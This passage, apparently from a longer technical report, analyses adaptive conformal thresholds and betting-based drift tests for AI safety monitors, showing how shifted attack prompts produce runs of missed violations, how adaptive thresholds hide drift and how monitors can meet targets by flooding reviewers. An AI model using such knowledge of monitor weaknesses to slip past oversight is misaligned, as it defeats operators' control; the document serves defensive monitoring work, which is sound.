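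The general bound is often very loose. Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock volatility with a 10% error target and γ = 0.005. Under their version of the bound, it would take 9,050 trading days, about 36 years, to guarantee an average error rate within two percentage points of the target. But on the four stocks they plotted, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from independent errors at the target rate. They chose those four out of twelve because the method with a fixed error level clearly failed on them, but they report that ACI did well on all twelve.

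### A run through a shift

The table shows the miss rule with η = α = 0.05. Violations mostly score well above 0.6 at first. After the fourth violation, attackers switch to a new style of prompt that scores around 0.5.

| Labelled violation | Score | Threshold before | Result | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.6000 | caught | 0.6025 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.6025 | caught | 0.6050 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.6050 | missed | 0.5575 |
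| 4 | 0.90 | 0.5575 | caught | 0.5600 |
| 5 (after the shift) | 0.52 | 0.5600 | missed | 0.5125 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.5125 | missed | 0.4650 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.4650 | caught | 0.4675 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.4675 | missed | 0.4200 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.4200 | caught | 0.4225 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.4225 | caught | 0.4250 |

The monitor missed four of ten violations, 3.5 more than the target allows, so the threshold fell by 3.5 × η, or 0.175. Lowering the threshold by d takes d/η excess misses, whatever order the violations arrive in. If the threshold then stays near 0.425, these excess misses are never offset and only shrink as a share of all violations. After 350 violations, the average miss rate is still 6%.

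### The update as gradient descent

The rule is online gradient descent, which lowers a loss a little after each observation. Here the loss is the quantile loss, or pinball loss. For a violation with score s and threshold t, it is α(s − t) if the monitor catches the violation and (1 − α)(t − s) if the monitor misses it. The slope with respect to t is −α after a catch and 1 − α after a miss. A step of size η against the slope therefore raises the threshold by ηα after a catch and lowers it by η(1 − α) after a miss, as above.

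If violations come from a fixed distribution, the expected loss is smallest when the threshold is the α-quantile of their scores, so that a share α of violations score at or below it. At a threshold where the monitor misses a share p of violations, the average slope of the loss is p(1 − α) − (1 − p)α = p − α, which is zero when p = α.

The slope depends only on whether the score was above or below the threshold, so missing a violation by 0.01 moves the threshold as far as missing it by 0.5, regardless of the harm done. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls this severity-blindness and counts an error with cost c, scaled between 0 and 1, as 1 + βc errors, where β sets how much severity matters. With β = 4 and a target α of 5%, the costliest miss would lower a monitor's threshold about five times as far as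 a harmless one. Since the weighted errors average α in the long run, the ordinary miss rate ends up at or below α, which for a monitor would mean more false alarms. Wu and colleagues report fewer and less costly constraint violations than with standard ACI, but they tested controllers for physical systems, not monitors that read activations.

### Choosing the step size

Suppose violation scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the threshold has settled at 0.525, where the monitor misses 5% of violations. A shift then spreads the scores evenly between 0.2 and 0.7. The old threshold now misses 65% of violations, and the correct one is 0.225. The table compares three step sizes with α = 5%. The third column replaces each outcome with its expected value, as Gibbs and Candès do in part of their analysis. This removes random variation, so the gap to the target shrinks by the same factor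 after every label.

| Step η | Excess misses needed to lower the threshold by 0.30 | Miss rate 20 labelled violations after the shift | Fall in threshold after one miss | Labelled violations for the two-point bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 60 | 54% | 0.005 | 10,050 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 12% | 0.048 | 1,050 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 5% | 0.19 | 300 |

The largest step makes the threshold unstable, even though it looks best in three of the four columns. With η = 0.2, one miss at 0.225 drops the threshold to 0.035, far below every violation score, and it takes 17 catches in a row to bring it back above 0.2. In the meantime, the monitor flags many more benign items than it needs to. A step of 1 would reduce the two-point bound to 100 labels but swing the threshold from one end of the range to the other, so minimising the bound is a poor way to choose the step.

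Gibbs and Candès derive that the best step size is proportional to the square root of how far the correct error level moves between observations. Nobody knows that distance in advance, so they treat the result as intuition and choose 0.005 because it kept the working level fairly stable. In their work on PID control, Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step size to a tenth of the highest score in a recent window.

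With a fixed step size, the threshold never settles, even if the data distribution stays the same. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove this for independent draws from one distribution, a fixed score function and a rational α. They show that the threshold returns infinitely often both to values with perfect coverage and to values with none. A monitor would therefore catch every violation in some periods and miss every one in others. The theorem gives no timescale for this. In the example with η = 0.05, a single miss pushes the threshold below all violation scores, but rising above all of them would take a run of lucky catches too long to ever occur in a deployment.

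Shrinking the steps at the right rate removes the oscillation. The threshold converges to the α-quantile if the data keep coming from one distribution, that quantile is unique, and the step at the k-th label is proportional to k^(−1/2 − ε), with ε between 0 and 1/2. If the scores are also continuous, the error rate at each moment converges to the target, which a fixed step can't achieve.

Shrinking steps correct the threshold more slowly if the data shift. For scores between 0 and 1, the worst-case bound becomes (1 + η_1) / (η_K K), where η_K is the latest and smallest step. With steps of 0.5 × k^(−0.6), bringing this bound down to two percentage points takes about 276,000 labelled violations instead of 1,050. By the 1,050th violation the step has shrunk to 0.008, and lowering the threshold by 0.30 would take roughly 39 excess misses. The operator can reset to a larger step after detecting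 a shift, and the long-run bound still goes to zero if resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too fast between them.

### Conformal PID control

PID controllers regulate machinery by combining a response to the current error, a response to the accumulated error and a prediction of where the error is heading. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* applies the same three parts to a conformal threshold:

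- The proportional part is quantile tracking with a fixed step. Its long-run guarantee requires bounded scores, though the operator doesn't need to know the bound.
- The integral part adds a correction that depends on the running total of errors above or below target. The correction grows without limit as the total approaches a ceiling. On a monitor it would force the threshold low enough to guarantee a catch, so it works even for unbounded scores. The ceiling may rise over time, but more slowly than the number of labels.
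- The third part, the scorecaster, is a separate model that predicts the relevant quantile of the next score. It helps only if the scores have a pattern to learn, such as a daily cycle.

The long-run guarantee holds even with a bad scorecaster, as long as its predictions stay within the same bounds as the scores, because the integral part eventually overrides it. But a bad scorecaster can still make the threshold worse from moment to moment. The method also has more settings to choose than ACI. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several PID controllers with different settings during operation instead of choosing one beforehand.

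The original 2023 tests were on forecasts. For weekly COVID-19 deaths in California, the official ensemble's 80% intervals missed eight times in ten consecutive weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, and the PID version's missed three times. The scorecaster could learn from errors in other states, which went through the wave at about the same time. It would help a language-model monitor in the same way if a new attack reached one product before another, but not if attackers changed tactics without any pattern.

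A company with stable traffic therefore gains most from decaying steps, while a company whose traffic follows predictable cycles gains most from a scorecaster. A fixed step requires the fewest assumptions about when shifts will happen, but it keeps the threshold fluctuating.

### Low regret and correct coverage

Research on online learning usually judges such rules by regret, the total loss minus the loss of the best single threshold chosen in hindsight. ACI is gradient descent on the quantile loss, but *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that low regret on that loss doesn't guarantee the right error rate.

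Their counterexample has no regret and zero coverage, against a coverage target of 50%. The same construction works for a monitor with a 5% miss target. Suppose violations alternate between scores of 0.30 and 0.80, and the threshold alternates in step between 0.31 and 0.81. The monitor misses every violation by 0.01, so its loss is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 each time. The best fixed threshold, 0.30, has an average loss of 0.0125, so the alternating threshold has negative regret despite a miss rate of 100%.

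A regret bound alone doesn't exclude those thresholds, although no reasonable rule would pick them. Hitting a target miss rate doesn't guarantee low regret either. A monitor that ignores its scores and, in each run of 20 violations, flags everything through the first 19 and nothing for the twentieth has a miss rate of exactly 5% and a large regret.

Vanishing average regret implies the target error rate if scores are independent draws from one reasonably smooth distribution and the rule picks the threshold without looking at the next item. This no longer holds once the threshold depends on the kind of item, even if the draws are independent. If the two kinds of violation in the example arrived at random and the monitor used 0.31 for one kind and 0.81 for the other, it would again miss every violation. A company that sets separate thresholds for coding requests and ordinary chat therefore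 needs more than a regret bound to guarantee its target error rate.

Ramalingam and colleagues use a stricter measure, swap regret, which compares the rule with the best alternative separately for each threshold value used. In the example, lowering the threshold on only the rounds that used 0.31 would have reduced the loss, so the swap regret is large. They find that, for smooth enough scores, low swap regret is equivalent to having the right error rate at every threshold value the rule uses, which also rules out the monitor that doesn't use its scores.

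ACI's guarantee holds because its threshold stays within a bounded range. Ramalingam and colleagues extend this argument to the follow-the-regularised-leader family of online learning algorithms, and to several overlapping groups of traffic at once. For gradient descent, the error in each group's coverage is at most the size of the largest final parameter divided by the product of the step size and the number of items in the group.

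### Tests on learned latent states

The tests closest to an internal-state monitor come from robotics. A world model is a neural network that compresses camera images into an internal list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. A latent safety filter uses the latent state to estimate how safe a planned action is. If the estimate is below a threshold, the filter replaces the action with one from a more cautious policy.

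*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses ACI to adjust that threshold. One step after each action, the filter uses the new latent state to recompute how safe the action was. If the earlier estimate was too optimistic by more than the current margin, ACI counts an error and widens the margin. In two simulated driving tasks, this led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data. The long-run guarantee covers errors in the learned safety value, so it bounds actual accidents only to the extent that this value is accurate.

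In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) built a case in which the error signal used by Huriot and colleagues failed. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the zone, the signal stayed at zero for several steps because the value function was consistent with the world model's mistaken predictions. The threshold didn't adapt, and the car hit an obstacle.

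Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one inferred from the next camera image. ACI turns past distances into a radius around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum, using a 20% error target and a step size of 0.05. The filter then evaluates the planned action by the least safe state within that radius. The distance rose sharply in the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time.

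They also compared their filter with three others on a robot arm. In simulation, the arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate. When they changed the world model's time step or delayed its images, their filter had the highest success rate, but a filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe had fewer failures because it often stopped the arm before the task was finished. They also replayed recorded successes and failures on a real arm tipping a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs under three conditions. With delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

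The formal guarantee contributes little to these results. For the real arm, the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of a run's T steps. In a ten-second run at the arm's 15 steps per second, the error could therefore exceed the radius in up to 56% of steps without violating that bound. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with calibration runs, which Cao and Bansal acknowledge may not hold once the filter starts intervening.

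The number of safe actions a filter blocks depends on the latent state as well as the threshold. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calibrated fixed thresholds at the same conformal level for three kinds of latent state in a visual navigation task. The filter that blocked the fewest safe actions used the latent state in which safe and unsafe actions overlapped least.

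These robots get feedback automatically, because the next camera image shows how wrong the last prediction was. At 15 steps per second, Cao and Bansal's ACI rule would collect the 850 outcomes it needs for a two-point bound in under a minute. A monitor for harmful requests gets no automatic feedback and usually depends on human reviewers. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses ACI as a baseline for classifying prompts as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 79% on ordinary prompts to 59% on adversarial rewrites, so the shift was severe. However, the monitor classified the prompts themselves and did not read the activations of a model answering them. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied several safety classifiers under drift and left ACI for future work. No published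 experiment appears to have run ACI on a probe that reads a language model's activations, such as the ones Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini.

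## What does the long-run guarantee leave unprotected?

An operator who replaces a certified threshold with an adaptive one gives up a guarantee about the next item and gets one about the whole record. The new guarantee holds for any stream of data, but it doesn't give the probability that the monitor will catch the next violation.

| Method | What it bounds | When the bound holds | Labels needed during deployment |
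|---|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold | Error rate of the threshold in use | With confidence 1 − δ, if independent items keep coming from the calibration distribution | None |
| Split conformal threshold | Error rate averaged over possible calibration sets | If new items are exchangeable with the calibration set | None |
| ACI with a fixed step | Share of errors among labelled items so far | Always, if scores stay in a known range and labels are correct | One for every item that counts towards the bound |

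### The price of having both

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out how far the two kinds of guarantee conflict. They look for a method that keeps the error rate close to its target at every moment if the data are stable, and also keeps the average error after T labels within a constant times T^(−β) of the target, whatever the data. A larger β means a tighter long-run bound, and fixed-step ACI has the tightest, β = 1. For β up to 1/2, adding the long-run bound does not make the total deviation from the target on stable data grow faster. The deviations sum to order √T, as they do for split conformal prediction alone. For a larger β, they must sum to order T^β.

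The conflict comes from chance variation in the number of misses. Suppose a threshold misses each violation independently with probability exactly 5%. The number of misses then has a standard deviation of 22 over 10,000 violations and 218 over a million. ACI with η = α = 0.05 keeps the total within 21 of its target in both cases. Its long-run miss rate therefore varies less than that of a perfectly calibrated threshold, because ACI moves the threshold to cancel random variation that needed no correction.

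Gui and colleagues' method uses split conformal prediction until the next outcome could break the long-run limit, then outputs either every possible label or none. The equivalent monitor would sometimes flag an item regardless of its score. It would also sometimes let one through regardless of its score to keep the miss rate from falling too far below target, and no operator wants deliberate misses. Gui and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears, in terms of rates, if only one side of the limit is tight.

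A monitor needs only an upper limit on misses, so an operator can keep both guarantees by certifying a threshold for misses and never letting the miss rule raise the threshold above that ceiling. Lowering the threshold never increases misses, so the certificate holds at every moment as long as the distribution doesn't change. The ceiling also preserves the upper half of the long-run bound, so K labelled violations produce at most αK + t_1/η + (1 − α) misses, where t_1 is the starting threshold. However, the ceiling causes extra false alarms, and the operator still needs enough independent violations to certify it.

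### Misses that cluster in time

ACI's threshold stays within a range of width 1 + η, so the number of misses in any stretch of labelled violations exceeds α times the number of violations by less than (1 + η)/η. If the monitor misses all K violations in a stretch, the excess is (1 − α)K, so K must be below (1 + η)/(η(1 − α)). The table gives the resulting worst cases for α = 5%.

| Step η | Longest possible run of misses | Most misses in any 100 violations | Most misses in any 1,000 violations |
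|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 211 | 100 | 250 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 25 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 10 | 55 |

These runs require a threshold near 1 and violations that score near 0. From a threshold of 0.6, the longest run is 13 with η = 0.05 and 127 with η = 0.005. The counts also hold only if each label arrives before the next violation. If review takes a day, the monitor can miss a whole day's violations before the threshold moves.

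A long run of misses may not show up in the average miss rate. With η = 0.05, 22 misses in a row followed by 418 catches return the threshold to exactly where it started, and the miss rate over the 440 violations is 5%. A stream could repeat this cycle indefinitely. Gibbs and Candès (2021) describe their long-run bound as roughly tight for the period just after a bad start, and a sudden shift puts the threshold in much the same position.

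A larger step shortens the runs of missed violations but makes the threshold erratic. A ceiling on the threshold shortens them without changing the step. With η = 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.3, the monitor can miss at most 7 violations in a row.

Dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI) instead tries to choose the step size as the data arrive. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) run eight copies of ACI side by side, with steps from 0.001 to 0.128. After each label, the method cuts each copy's weight according to its quantile loss, then shares a small part of the total weight equally among all eight. The working level is the weighted average of the copies' levels. The sharing prevents a copy with a large step from losing all its weight during a quiet period, so it can regain influence after a shift.

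They bound the average loss over any window whose length is chosen in advance, relative to a target that may itself move. If the window has n labels and the correct level moves a total distance V within it, the excess loss is of order √(log n / n) + √(V/n). Turning this into a bound on the error rate requires two more assumptions: the ranks of new scores among past ones are spread over the whole range, with no gaps, and the error rate changes smoothly with the working level. A scorer that returns only a few distinct values, as GPT-4o did in Bista and colleagues' phishing test, would violate the second assumption.

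Even then, the bound is too loose to certify a monitor. Gibbs and Candès's inequalities still allow a root-mean-square deviation of roughly 45 percentage points with no drift, evenly spread ranks, a 10% target and the window of 500 they used to set the other parameters. Their simulations, where they could compute the true error rate at each moment, are better evidence for DtACI. It tracked gradual drift and sudden jumps, and did only slightly worse than two other methods when the data were stable. With its usual settings, DtACI loses ACI's guarantee of an exact long-run average, but Gibbs and Candès found the resulting bias too small to matter in their examples.

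Another way to get local accuracy is to recalibrate only when something has changed. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) does this with DriftOCP, which scans recent blocks of outcomes and starts a new calibration stage when a block's error rate is too far from the target. Gui and colleagues note that this kind of theory covers independent observations whose distribution jumps or drifts by a limited amount, and gives no long-run bound for arbitrary streams.

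### Misses that cluster by kind

Suppose 95% of violations score between 0.6 and 1, and the other 5%, all requests in one unusual format, score between 0.2 and 0.5. Any threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 misses every violation in that format and no others, so the overall miss rate is exactly 5%. Even if the threshold starts at 0.15, where the monitor catches every violation, the miss rule raises it until 5% are missed, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. With small steps, the threshold then stays mostly between 0.5 and 0.6.

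The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each group of traffic. When an item can belong to several groups, such as "in French" and "about chemistry", Ramalingam and colleagues set its threshold by adding up one parameter for each of its groups, and each labelled outcome changes only those parameters. Their bound divides by the number of items in the group, so rare groups get the weakest protection. Even when groups don't overlap, and the method amounts to a separate ACI rule for each, a group needs 1,050 labelled violations for the two-point bound at η = 0.05. If the group supplies 5% of violations, that takes 21,000 labelled violations in total, or 2.1 million requests if violations make up 1% of traffic and reviewers find them all.

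The operator must also know which groups an item belongs to before the monitor decides. The operator can know the language, product or prompt length by then, but usually not the kind of attack, which reviewers learn only by reading the request. A new kind of attack has no group of its own until someone defines one.

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger guarantee with an algorithm called MVP. MVP divides the range of thresholds into buckets and records, for each combination of group and bucket, how far coverage has been above or below target. For a new item, it adds up the records of the item's groups in each bucket, finds two neighbouring buckets where the total changes sign, and picks at random between two thresholds on either side of their boundary. In every combination of group and bucket, the expected coverage error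 shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of items in that combination. This property, called multivalid coverage, holds even against an adversary who reacts to past thresholds, provided that scores don't concentrate on single values. But each combination now needs enough labels of its own, and 20 groups and 20 buckets make 400 combinations.

In one test on 20 years of stock returns, Bastani and colleagues defined 20 overlapping groups of trading days and added different disturbances to each. MVP kept the right coverage in every group, but ACI did not.

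However, MVP failed to follow drifting data in simulations by Gibbs and Candès because it gives old outcomes as much weight as recent ones. So if traffic both varies by group and shifts abruptly, an operator can't assume that a method built for one problem will handle the other.

### A target met by flooding reviewers

A monitor can meet its target miss rate even when its score contains no information. If violations and benign items have the same score distribution, any threshold flags the same share of both, so a threshold that misses 5% of violations also flags 95% of benign items. The security team that screens 50,000 emails a day would have about 47,000 legitimate ones flagged.

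The table shows how a monitor reaches this state as its score becomes worse at separating violations from benign cases. The mean benign score stays at 0 while the mean violation score falls from 3 to 0. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1. The miss rule has time to settle at each stage.

| Mean violation score | AUROC | Threshold under the miss rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Miss rate if the threshold had stayed at 1.36 |
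|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.36 | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 5% | 36% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.76 | −0.64 | 5% | 74% | 64% |
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.64 | 5% | 95% | 91% |

Bastani and colleagues saw a related failure when they gave ACI the stock data sorted by increasing score instead of by time. ACI kept its average coverage on target, but on most days its prediction interval was the entire range of possible values. MVP tracked the rising scores and produced intervals of sensible width. It probably succeeded here because the steadily rising scores kept moving it into buckets with little history. It probably failed in Gibbs and Candès's simulations because the scores swung back and forth, which returned it to buckets full of old outcomes.

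*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) requires checking coverage separately at each threshold because this exposes a method that alternates between flagging everything and flagging nothing. But the check doesn't prevent the false alarms in the last row of the table, where the monitor flags 95% of benign traffic. That monitor passes because its threshold is constant and its miss rate at that threshold is exactly 5%.

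The operator can see this only by measuring the false-alarm rate as well as the miss rate. Benign items are plentiful, so the false-alarm rate is relatively easy to measure. A random sample of 400 benign items is enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 36% to within about five percentage points.

### Drift that the threshold hides

Under a fixed threshold, the drift in the table would have been obvious to anyone with labelled violations, because the miss rate would have risen from 5% to 26% and then 64%. The miss rule keeps that rate at 5% in all four rows, so a dashboard that shows only the controlled error rate would not reveal the drift.

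Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, describe a case where a fixed threshold exposed a problem. They studied question-answering systems that return a set of candidate answers, and counted a miss when the set left out the correct one. After a swap to a weaker model, a threshold calibrated on the old model's scores gave a miss rate of 15.4%, against a target of 10%. Recalibrating on fresh data from the new model lowered it to 8.9%. ACI would also have moved the rate back towards 10% by allowing more answers into each set, so an operator who watched only misses might not have noticed that the new model was worse.

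*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) notes that most work on online conformal prediction under drift adjusts only the threshold and takes the underlying model as given. Gibbs and Candès warn that prediction sets grow over time if the model stays fixed while the data drift. For a monitor, the equivalent is a growing number of false alarms from a probe that isn't updated. Gui and colleagues say it is an open question how to keep prediction sets informative under drift while preserving a long-run guarantee.

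A falling threshold is itself a warning, because it falls as misses exceed the target. With η = 0.05, the fall from 1.36 to 0.36 in the table takes 20 more misses than the target allows. Even without drift, the threshold would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.11 at the first row's settings, so a fall of 0.1 means little, but a fall of 1 is strong evidence of change. An alert with a known error probability requires a formal drift test.

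An operator can't tell from a falling threshold alone whether all scores have dropped or only those of violations. They can find out by also watching the false-alarm rate, which rises only if the drop is limited to violations.

The false-alarm rule uses only benign items, so its threshold doesn't move when violations start to score lower, and the threshold's path gives no warning of the change.

### Where an average is enough

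In an average, later successes make up for earlier failures, which is wrong when a violation causes irreversible harm. A certificate at 5% also lets some violations through, but unlike the long-run guarantee, it limits the risk from each one as long as the distribution doesn't change. Huriot and colleagues face the same problem with driving filters, since a car that has crashed can't make up for it with safe steps later.

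With η = 0.05, lowering the target α from 5% to 0.1% shortens the longest possible run of misses only from 22 to 21. Certifying a fixed threshold at 0.1% would take at least 2,995 independent violations, and hardly any operator has that many for a catastrophic category. Such categories need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the monitor's score, such as human approval before any irreversible action.

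The long-run guarantee suits review workload much better. A needless review takes about the same time whichever email caused it, the time adds up, and a quiet afternoon can offset a busy morning. If the security team applies the false-alarm rule with a 1% target and η = 0.05, any stretch of K labelled legitimate emails produces fewer than 0.01K + 21 false alarms. For a day with 49,500 legitimate emails, that means fewer than 516, even if the mix of emails changes overnight. The bound requires a prompt, correct label for every legitimate email, including those the monitor didn't flag.

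## How can a running test show that the guarantee has failed?

Nothing in a certificate for a fixed threshold shows when drift has made it invalid, so the operator has to test the certificate against newly labelled items. This test issues drift alerts about the monitor's error rate, whereas the monitor's own alarms are about single items.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Suppose a company labels a random sample of benign requests every day and uses a standard test at the 5% significance level to check whether the false-alarm rate has risen above 5%. One such test has at most a 5% chance of a false alert, but thirty independent ones have up to a 79% chance of producing at least one. If each test uses all the data so far, each day's result resembles the last, so the chance of a false alert grows more slowly, but it keeps growing. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk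 of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a stream whose mean never changed. A standard lower bound on the mean stayed within its 10% error rate when they checked it once, but soon exceeded that rate when they recomputed it as data arrived.

*Who Drifted* (2026) found the same problem in scores from a language model that grades other models' answers. A rolling-window test, repeated after every observation, gave false alerts on 75% of the drift-free streams from one data set and 67% of those from another. A betting test of the kind described below gave false alerts on 3%.

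The company could instead give each successive daily test a smaller share of the total allowed error. If the i-th test gets 6/(π²i²) of a 5% allowance, the shares add up to 5%, but the test on day 30 must reach significance at about 0.003%. With pooled data this is stricter than necessary, because it counts each test as a separate chance of error although successive tests share most of their data.

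### A test by betting

The betting approach keeps one running total of evidence against the guarantee. The null hypothesis is that each benign item has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, whatever happened before it. The evidence starts at 1, and after each labelled benign item the operator multiplies it by

1 + λ(x − 0.05)

where x is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 if it stayed silent. The bet λ lies between 0 and 20, so the evidence can't become negative. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the average factor is 1 + λ(p − 0.05), which is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. A gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis in this way can't expect to make money.

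An e-process is a non-negative running total whose expected value, if the null hypothesis is true, is at most 1 no matter when the operator stops. Ville's inequality (1939) states that, under the null, such a total has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. Suppose the gambler starts with one dollar and stops on reaching 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 1/20, the gambler's average final wealth would exceed one dollar, which is impossible without a favourable bet. The company can therefore check the evidence after every label, indefinitely, and issue an alert when the total reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

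If the company expects the rate to rise to 20%, the evidence grows fastest with λ = (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.16. A false alarm then multiplies the evidence by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and a silent result multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.842. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 20% rate divided by its probability at a 5% rate. The table tracks the evidence over nine labelled items.

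| Labelled benign item | Monitor | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | silent | 0.842 | 0.84 |
| 2 | silent | 0.842 | 0.71 |
| 3 | false alarm | 4 | 2.84 |
| 4 | silent | 0.842 | 2.39 |
| 5 | silent | 0.842 | 2.01 |
| 6 | silent | 0.842 | 1.69 |
| 7 | false alarm | 4 | 6.78 |
| 8 | silent | 0.842 | 5.71 |
| 9 | false alarm | 4 | 22.8 |

The evidence passes 20 at the ninth item, so the company issues an alert. An ordinary test planned in advance for exactly nine items would have given a p-value of 0.8%, which is stronger than the 1 in 22.8 (4.4%) from betting. The betting result is weaker because the betting test allows the company to stop at any time.

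The average growth in the logarithm of the evidence per label determines how long detection takes. With the best bet, it is

p log(p/0.05) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.95).

At a true rate of 20%, the growth is 0.140 per label. The log of the evidence must reach log 20, which is 3.00, so detection takes about 21 labels. At 10%, the best bet is 1.05 and the growth is 0.0207, so detection takes about 145 labels. The true averages are nearer 25 and 160, because the last false alarm usually carries the evidence well past 20.

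The company won't know the new rate in advance, and betting too much is worse than betting too little. If the rate is 10%, the evidence from the bet designed for 20% shrinks on average, while the bet designed for 10% still detects a rate of 20% in about 31 labels. The company can also split the initial dollar evenly between the two bets and add the results. The total reaches 20 once either bet has multiplied its stake by 40, which takes about 26 labels at a rate of 20% and 179 at 10%.

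### Why the bet comes before the label

The operator must fix λ before seeing each label. If the operator instead chose λ after seeing the label, using 20 for a false alarm and 0 for a silent result, the evidence would never fall, and the first false alarm would multiply it by 20. At a true rate of exactly 5%, the guarantee still holds, but the average factor per label would be 1.95 instead of 1, and a false alert would come after 20 labels on average.

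The operator can use earlier labels to choose the bet, though. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, trained a small neural network on past batches to place the next bet. They ran the same prompts through an original model and a modified one, scored the outputs for a property such as toxicity, and bet that the scores would differ. They also divided each factor by a constant that depends on how much change the user will tolerate, so small differences don't count as evidence.

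The operator must also ignore the monitor's decisions when choosing which items to label. If reviewers labelled only flagged requests, every benign item in the test would be a false alarm.

An alert is evidence that the false-alarm rate is above 5%, but not that it has changed. With a split conformal threshold, the rate is often above 5% from the start, so given enough labels, the test would often issue an alert even without drift. With a certified threshold, the rate seldom starts above 5%.

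If the company also runs an adaptive threshold, the test must judge each item against the original certified threshold. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) simulated an adaptive threshold on a stream with faults. A sudden fault of four standard deviations raised the alarm rate to 26% before the threshold adjusted. When a gradual fault grew twice as large, the threshold moved along with it, so the alarm rate never rose above 14% and a test on those alarms would have had little to detect.

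### Testing for harmful drift

Much drift is harmless. If users start asking more questions about cooking, their requests may differ from earlier ones but still score far below the threshold. A test for any change in the traffic would raise an alert anyway.

Podkopaev and Ramdas test for an increase in a chosen error rate, which for a monitor could be the false-alarm rate or the miss rate.

1. Before deployment, use labelled data to compute an upper bound on the original error rate. The bound may be wrong with probability δ_S.
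2. During deployment, update a lower bound on the average error rate so far. The chance that this bound is ever wrong, at any time, is at most δ_T.
3. Issue an alert when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the operator has chosen, such as five percentage points.

The chance of ever issuing a false alert is at most δ_S + δ_T. Podkopaev and Ramdas usually set the two terms equal. The test doesn't require the new data to come from one distribution, and labels can arrive late or in batches.

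The original 2022 experiments gave distorted images to classifiers trained on clean ones. Of three distortions applied to handwritten digits, only shifting and stretching consistently triggered an alert, though it looked harmless to people. Another experiment used prediction sets that were supposed to miss the true label at most 10% of the time, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently triggered an alert.

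Averaging over the whole deployment makes the test slow to detect a failure that follows a long good period. Suppose the monitor has had a false-alarm rate of 4% over 10,000 labelled benign items, and the rate then jumps to 20%. The average doesn't pass 5% until another 667 labelled benign items have arrived. This null hypothesis remains true until then, so even an operator who knew every probability exactly would have to wait that long for it to become false.

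### Tests that restart themselves

The betting test also becomes slow after a long quiet period. While the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, the bet designed for a 20% rate loses about 9% of its value per label, so after 200 labels the evidence is typically around seven billionths. If the rate then rises to 20%, the evidence takes about 156 labels to reach a value of 20, instead of the 21 labels it would take starting from 1.

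CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this by restarting the bet whenever the evidence is below 1. If L is the factor from the newest label, the update is

new evidence = L × max(old evidence, 1).

The related Shiryaev–Roberts rule updates the evidence to L × (old evidence + 1), as if a new gambler with one dollar joined at every label. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalised both rules. An e-detector is a non-negative running total. If nothing has changed, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of labels seen by then. An operator who raises an alert when the total reaches 1/α will therefore wait at least 1/α labels on average for a false alert.

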